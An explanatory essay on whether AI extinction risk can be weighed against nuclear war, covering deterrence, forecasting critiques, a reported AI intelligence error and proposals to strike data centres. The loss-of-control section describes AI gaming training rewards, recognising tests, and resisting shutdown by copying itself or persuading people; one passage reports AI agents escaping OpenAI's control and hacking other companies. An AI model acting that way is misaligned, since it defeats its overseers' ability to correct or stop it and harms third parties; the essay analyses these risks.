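# Is AI Risk Too Speculative to Weigh Against Nuclear War?

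## The two dangers and how they came to be compared

Since 2023, researchers, officials and journalists have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence belongs in the same class of danger as nuclear war, and over what a government should do if reducing one risk meant increasing the other. A government could face this choice if a rival state were building a very capable AI system and some of the government's advisers said the system would threaten everyone alive, including the rival's own citizens. Diplomacy, sabotage, a cyberattack or missiles might stop the project. But if the rival had nuclear weapons, an attack on its territory could escalate to nuclear war.

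The government would have to choose with incomplete information. It might not know how close the rival was. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the arrival of such a system might be gradual or impossible to observe from outside. Nobody could confidently predict what the finished system would do or how the rival's leaders would respond to the attack.

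### Nuclear deterrence

TIME's 2025 opinion article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recounts that the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years. After Soviet scientists caught up, neither country could reliably protect its cities from the other's bombs, and each came to rely on the threat of retaliation for its safety. This kind of deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, is called mutual assured destruction.

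The threat is believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. Strategists call these weapons second-strike forces, and they are typically missiles on submarines hidden at sea or on mobile road launchers. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attacker could destroy 95 per cent of them at once. The remaining fifteen could ruin fifteen cities, a loss that hardly any war aim could justify. The attacker would need to find nearly every warhead and be sure it had done so. Concealment therefore matters at least as much as numbers, and a technology that might find submarines is alarming even if it turns out not to work.

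Nuclear escalation occurs when a crisis or conventional war grows into the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody has to intend it at the outset. A plan published in September 2026 by Hu Xijin, a retired Chinese journalist writing as a private citizen, illustrates how it could happen. *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (Hu, 2026) urged China to treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. China would hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and fire intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads at the American mainland, keeping its nuclear weapons as a last resort. But American crews tracking an incoming missile could not tell what kind of warhead it carried, and they would have minutes to decide how to respond.

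Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop a computing project that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might do so again if the alternative were a rival with an unbeatable lead.

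### Advanced AI and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues define it by comparison with the most competent humans, while CNAS defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, but a 2025 CNAS commentary held that no one knows whether it is possible. Some of this disagreement is about how to define AGI rather than what the machines can do.

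Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In the usual account, AGI could lead to superintelligence by speeding up AI research. Systems that can do the work of AI researchers improve the algorithms and help to design better chips and manufacture more of them, and the improved systems then do the next round faster. Researchers call a runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think that AI agents already helping to write AI software is arguably an early stage of the process. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

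Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. The argument that this could happen starts with how developers train these systems. The reward they give for behaviour is only a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also shows what a system does but not why. Systems with quite different goals can behave equally well until circumstances change, and the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them. Finally, more resources make nearly any goal easier to achieve, and being shut down makes it impossible. A system much smarter than the people overseeing it would therefore have a reason to resist them. It might also be able to, by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it on.

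None of this requires malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with a green-energy project that floods an anthill even though the engineer in charge has nothing against ants. They concede that nobody can be sure a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. Experts also disagree about whether developers would notice the problem while they could still fix it. Much of the later argument about force depends on that disagreement, because a danger noticed early leaves time for milder remedies.

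The two dangers are connected. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, and so neutralise the second-strike forces on which deterrence depends. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed them. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear alone, justified or not, could make states quicker to launch in a crisis. They also worry that competition in military AI would shorten the time for decisions and tempt some governments to let machines decide on a launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A government that weighs AI risk against nuclear risk may therefore find that some of the nuclear risk comes from AI and belongs on both sides of the comparison.

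### Extinction, catastrophe and a shift in power

People who warn about AI and people who warn about nuclear war often have different outcomes in mind. These include human extinction, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions or billions of people but leaves survivors who may rebuild, and a shift in power that need not kill anyone. In the extreme case of such a shift, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A nuclear war that kills billions is therefore an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and one state's dominance is existential only if it is both lasting and very bad.

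How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors depends on whether future generations count. If only people now alive count, the death of all eight billion is twice as bad as the death of four billion. If the generations who would never be born also count, there is no obvious limit to how much worse extinction is, and even a small chance of it can outweigh a large chance of a war with survivors.

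The article in TIME shows how easily the danger of extinction can be confused with that of a shift in power. It invites readers to imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and concludes that American national security would be "deeply and existentially threatened", whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. If Beijing could not control it, everyone would be in danger, Chinese leaders would have the same reason to stop as American ones, and an American project of the same kind would be no safer. If Beijing could, the system would threaten the power and independence of China's rivals before it threatened anyone's life. Even that threat may be overstated, since CNAS argues that AGI would not bring dominance by itself, because a state would have to find uses for it that work and are worth their cost. Someone could therefore accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction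 but not to prevent a shift in power.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics who call AI risk speculative may mean that nothing like it has ever happened, that no tested model predicts it, or that experts disagree about it. These are separate complaints. No one has seen a large asteroid end a civilisation, yet astronomers can calculate the paths of the big ones they have found and hardly disagree about the results. Economists have a long record of financial crashes to study but still cannot say when the next one will come.

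Judged by precedent, AI risk looks more speculative than nuclear war. No one has built a superintelligence, let alone lost control of one. There have been smaller incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got loose inside the developer OpenAI in 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Those agents acted outside their developer's control for a time, but that is still some way from AI that nobody can stop. Nuclear weapons already exist, and people have seen and studied their effects, as VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* stresses. But the precedent for nuclear war is limited. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in 1945, when no enemy could respond with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a war in which both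 used them, so no one can estimate the probability of such a war by counting past cases.

The two dangers differ more sharply in how well they can be modelled, at least as far as the weapons go. Governments have carried out some two thousand nuclear test explosions, and physicists can predict blast and heat well. No comparable theory predicts an AI system's goals from how developers trained it. Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can "constructively define" a thing that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but removing a reason to think the risk is small gives no reason to think it is large. Tested physics doesn't settle the nuclear question either, because it can't predict whether a frightened government will fire a warhead.

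Experts disagree about AI risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while the majority put the chance lower. This disagreement is a reason to distrust any single estimate, but it does not show that the true probability is low.

A risk is speculative in the strict sense when its probability rests mainly on argument and judgment, because there is no record of similar events and no tested model. Human extinction caused by AI fits that description, as do the chance that a strike on a rival's data centres would end in nuclear war and the prospect that AGI would let one country dominate the world. The CNAS report on this last prospect assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation".

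### From shared hazard to possible target

In March 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that preventing human extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. VICE and others immediately attacked the claim.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a much milder statement with far more signatories. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* describes its purpose as making it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and letting experts see how many others shared it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders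 did not sign. Some signatories had worked on nuclear issues, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The sentence ranks AI extinction as a priority beside nuclear war, but it gives no probability for either and does not mention force. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In that release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that countries had worked together to reduce the danger of nuclear war and should make the same effort over AI. Nothing in the release supports accepting more of one danger to reduce the other.

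Over the next two years, people increasingly used the nuclear analogy to describe competition between states. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One of its commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Dumbacher (2025) disputed the analogy in *The Path of Most Resistance*, observing that strategists think of nuclear weapons whenever a new technology appears. Dumbacher expected AGI to follow the path of innovations that do not cause physical destruction.

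Events in 2026 made the idea of attacking data centres less abstract. On 1 March drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented deliberate targeting of such commercial sites in a military operation. The summary of CNAS's report, published in late August, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Press coverage focused on the most violent option, military strikes. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was among the soberer headlines; Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described the idea as bombing data centres "to smithereens". Hu's reply from Beijing appeared the same week and noted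 that Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, had conceded that such action could drag both countries into all-out war. Later that month Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, accused the technology world of inventing doomsdays while ignoring a real flare-up between nuclear powers.

By the end of 2026, the participants had settled into roughly five positions. Critics such as VICE hold that human extinction from AI is too speculative to compare with a danger as concrete as nuclear war. Yudkowsky holds that superintelligence would kill everyone, so preventing it should take priority over avoiding a nuclear exchange. Advocates of an American race to AGI think the worst outcome is China getting there first. Rendall and colleagues oppose the race because it could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to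 deter one another from seeking AI dominance by making clear that they would sabotage any rival's attempt.

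## The case that AI extinction is too speculative to set beside nuclear war

Critics such as VICE mostly appeal to the common-sense point that nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more carefully that no one can estimate the probability of AI extinction well enough for a government to act on it. They do not claim that AI could never end humanity. If they are right, an official who compares a 10 per cent chance of AI extinction with the chance of a nuclear war is using a guess for the AI figure.

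Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would accept that number without evidence, but they think people often accept such numbers in the AI debate. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for AI extinction.

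### Precedent, theory and judgment

A reference class is the set of similar past events from which someone estimates a probability. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

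Even a long record may not help if the event lies far outside it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to a death toll of all humanity gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

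Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of direct evidence, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Those assumptions are much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and they have no bearing on whether humans would lose control of AI.

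The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a high estimate of the risk of extinction from AI among AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among superforecasters, people who have scored well at forecasting short-range world events. The two groups' medians were only about eight times apart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

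How a question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. Titotal describes a survey in which members of the public gave a median 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Trained forecasters might have been more consistent, but at least one of the public's two estimates must be wildly wrong.

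### Why a track record would not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy may not make up for the lack of a theory, because skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to another. Being good at predicting elections, for example, does not make someone an authority on alien landings. They also argue on statistical grounds that a good record could hide a tendency to greatly overestimate small risks.

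Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. F is plainly better, but how many forecasts would it take to show that?

One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 0.5 per cent, F will score 0.004975 on average and G 0.005, a gap of 0.000025. But F and G differ on only about one event in a hundred, so the average gap across all events is about 0.0000003. Luck typically moves the score on a single event by about 0.2. Averaging over N events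 divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so F needs about a trillion events to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G.

If G's floor is ε, the average gap is about ε³/3, and the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁶. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the gap is about ε²/4 and the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Narayanan and Kapoor put that number at about a hundred million. They leave out constant factors that would raise it to about two billion, but nobody will ever make even a hundred million forecasts.

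The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so one of them may just get a luckier set. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. A simpler check is to collect three hundred events to which G gave a 1 per cent chance. If their true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If it was 1 per cent, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that none happened. With enough forecasts, we can therefore detect someone who exaggerates small risks in general. But the test would have to use ordinary rare events, such as freak storms or sudden resignations, and nobody knows whether skill at judging those carries over to extinction. The argument about track records rests on the lack of events similar to extinction, and the arithmetic adds less than it seems to.

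Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to report a higher number. A forecaster who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 2 per cent or one in a million does best to report the average, about 1 per cent. Anyone calculating expected deaths would need the same average, so this last effect is not really a bias.

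### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that uses a forecast to restrict what people may do owes them an explanation, which has to come from the forecaster. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The greater a policy's burdens, and the more unevenly they fall, the stronger the reasons for it must be. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would deprive companies and users of real benefits because of a speculative future risk. An attack on a nuclear-armed state would impose far greater burdens, including on people in other countries who had no vote on it.

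Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1 per cent chance of billions of deaths is such a large expected harm that stopping AI development might look justified. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it, however small, could seem to justify stopping. They compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

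Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which can transform society without being anything like a new species. In a passage quoted by the legal review site Jotwell, they say they see no need to plan for a world further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their advice as reducing uncertainty, building resilience, and avoiding drastic measures that would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

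This view is itself a forecast, and parts of it can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a version of the same blogger's critique posted on the forum LessWrong, counts both predictions among those that have failed or soon will. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper reporting that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, though persuading people is easier than getting them to act against their own interests. Such failures weaken the case for expecting slow change, but they don't supply the missing probability of extinction.

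### The Chinese ship

In The Intercept, Sam Biddle complains that predictions of extinction remain vague about how a language model would cause it. Some people suggest a new bioweapon, and others imagine thousands of AI agents hacking all vital infrastructure at once. Biddle contrasts these scenarios with an incident in spring 2026 in which humans were in charge throughout, but the use of AI, the article says, "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species".

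Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported for CNN on 18 September that a false intelligence report had circulated in the American military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot, drawing on open sources and classified signals intelligence, misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*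 (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it began, after they looked more closely at the report and found the error. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

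The talk of war has less support. One source said that the report "almost started a war", and CNN added that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. Some headlines emphasised war, including *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The news agency AFP was more careful. Its story, published in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), kept to what the sources had described, a boarding that nearly took place.

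A boarding would have led to extinction only if China had responded with force, the fighting had become nuclear, and the nuclear war had killed everyone. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of those steps from past cases, and multiplying guesses can mislead. Titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it, probably because a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Biddle's route to extinction is easier to picture than a superintelligence, and its beginning nearly happened, but the rest is speculative too.

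The incident is good evidence of a different danger, that people will make grave military decisions based on AI errors. Schuler, citing CNN, says that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project would depend on intelligence about what the rival was building, which could be harder to verify than a ship's cargo.

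Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but some of the people giving the warnings have little to gain. The alarm of September 2026 began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the odds above 10 per cent. Hubinger is sincere, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask where that estimate came from.

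### A threat nobody can define

James Fearon's doubt is more basic, because it concerns what the probability is supposed to measure. A constructive definition of superintelligence would say what such a system consists of or how to recognise one, whereas "far more capable than humans" only compares it with people. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises a similar problem using a standard formula, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The exposure is clear enough, since it could include everyone alive and all their descendants. But the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall thinks is too imprecise a term for a discussion of human extinction. If nobody can say what the hazard would do, it is hard to say how vulnerable people are to it.

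Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, but this only partly answers the objection. People who had never imagined a virus had still seen epidemics. They could judge the danger from its effects without understanding the cause, but nobody has seen the effects of a superintelligence.

The doubt is also hard to reconcile with Fearon's confidence that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If nobody can conceive of such a system, it is hard to be confident about its limits. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about those limits might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

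### Whether doubt favours leaving AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. Defenders of forecasting think the two underrate how useful such probabilities are, because words such as "negligible" or "urgent" mean different things to different readers, and a number at least makes a disagreement visible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people read numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent.

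Numbers can also show what would change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10 per cent. The sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance that AI will help someone black out the American power grid for a day, and the pessimist gives 80 per cent. If the blackout happens, the rules of probability let the sceptic raise the extinction estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, and the pessimist raise it to at most 12.5 per cent. Their estimates would still be far apart, but the blackout would be some evidence that the pessimist understands AI better.

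Forecasts can improve as evidence comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters had comparable cases for that question, so their success doesn't show that they can judge extinction. But they also lack good comparable cases for nuclear war. The nuclear-policy expert James Acton has compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons with forecasting a modern American election using only the results from before 1804. A government that refused to act on any probability without good comparable cases would have to set aside its nuclear estimates too.

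A reader makes the most direct objection in a comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asks how anyone can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Some theorists would describe such a state of knowledge with two numbers, belief (how far the evidence supports a claim) and plausibility (how far the evidence fails to rule it out).

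Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for domestic law, where the usual harm from waiting is that a law comes late. It is less obviously right when everyone might die, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

Another reader points out that a government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which it cannot learn from a single probability of doom. For asteroids the baseline is clear, because an asteroid stays on course if nobody acts. With AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean, because developers already work on making their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. Even with a trustworthy estimate of 10 per cent, a president would not know whether bombing a data centre would lower the risk to 9 per cent or raise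 it to 11.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres fails that test because it would risk nuclear war for no benefit if the AI risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty can support either side would also require policies to help if the risk is high. Leaving every AI project alone might not meet that requirement.

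## The case that preventing AI extinction should outrank avoiding nuclear war

The advice to avoid drastic measures looks reckless to anyone who is nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known person to hold that view, and he concludes that states should be ready to use force. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

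1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will very probably kill everyone.
2. A nuclear war would kill a great many people but leave survivors.
3. States that are willing to use force can keep anyone from building superintelligence.
4. States should therefore accept some risk of nuclear war if nothing safer will prevent superintelligence.

Yudkowsky ranks preventing AI extinction above avoiding nuclear war partly because nobody could learn from extinction. People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and trying again, which is impossible if the failure kills everyone. The survivors of a nuclear war could try again, though experts disagree about how many there would be and how well they would recover.

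This comparison doesn't depend on valuing future generations. A parent who cares only about their own children should prefer a war that some children survive to an extinction that none survive. A government that risked war to prevent extinction would not be sacrificing its citizens for the rest of the world, because they would die too if it did nothing.

### The TIME article and the clarification

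Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) for TIME in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall as training methods improved, and it would apply to governments and armies too.

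If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed allies should announce that preventing extinction from AI matters more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange. They should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He explained on Twitter that he meant the risk that a country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its data centre. He would accept that risk even if the country had threatened to retaliate. But he ruled out first use of nuclear weapons by the allies and saw no reason to use one on a data centre. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted on 13 April 2026, calls the taboo against first use one of the great triumphs of the post-war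 era and says that a conventional missile "will do quite well". The clarification affects who would be to blame for a nuclear war much more than how many people would die in it.

He also conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so a strike on a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the bombing is not a precedent for the harder case of striking a nuclear-armed country.

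### Why he would announce the threat

Yudkowsky thinks that wars often start because one government fails to foresee when another will fight. According to one historical account he cites, Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself in 1939, without diplomats to interpret them, and took their polite wording as conciliatory. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. An alliance that would bomb a data centre should therefore say so, or a country may build one believing that nobody will act. Yudkowsky thinks this would be true even if the alliance were wrong about AI, because the other country would still need to know what the alliance will do.

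Yudkowsky also thinks that anyone who proposes a law should admit that it rests on force, so that opponents can argue that the law doesn't justify using force. His example in the 2026 essay is North Korea, which has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it that the United States and China are terrified, and that the data centre will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its leaders, but he would support the strike despite that risk.

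Stating a threat plainly doesn't make it believable. If China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face strikes on its data centres, an American government that thought AI was safe would probably suspect a bluff and refuse. It might also hide its computers and speed up its research. Hu Xijin's demand that China treat an American strike on Chinese data centres as a declaration of war shows how Beijing sees the same threat when it comes from the United States.

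Yudkowsky instead imagines a situation in which the United States and China both fear superintelligence and together confront a country that does not. His argument does not support an American attack on China that leaves American projects running, because he thinks an American superintelligence would be just as deadly. If the great powers did agree, they could first try milder measures, such as cutting off a country's chip supply. The case for risking nuclear war would arise only if those failed.

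### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

MIRI's researchers have since written a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would stop work towards superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

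The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. To make cheating harder, the treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

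The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without permission. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to make the ban last without them.

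They admit that the treaty would deprive the world of useful AI, give up America's lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. But they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the ban on others, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

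### Article XII

The draft's Article XII, "Protective Actions", sets out when members could use force. Any member could act on credible evidence that someone was trying, or about to try, to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules. The target could be a private group or a state, including one that had not joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, members would first use measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

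The attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker would publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker a lot of discretion. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards and could call for sanctions if it had been unjustified.

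But no member would need the Council's permission in advance. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, or China attacked an American one, both countries would sit on the Council that reviewed the attack. The promise not to retaliate would also be least reliable in the most important cases. A nuclear power outside the treaty would not have made it, and a member that had secretly broken the ban on superintelligence might break this promise too. Article XII calls Protective Actions "escalatory" but does not mention nuclear retaliation, the risk that Yudkowsky insisted on stating in 2023.

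Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and want it to work even on leaders who think superintelligence would be good for them. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence and calls these attacks pre-emptive. But many would be preventive strikes, aimed at a threat that may arise later, and these are much harder to justify in law.

### Whether enforcement is a call for violence

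Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some of his opponents blamed the attack on people who warn of extinction and quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he says he never used.

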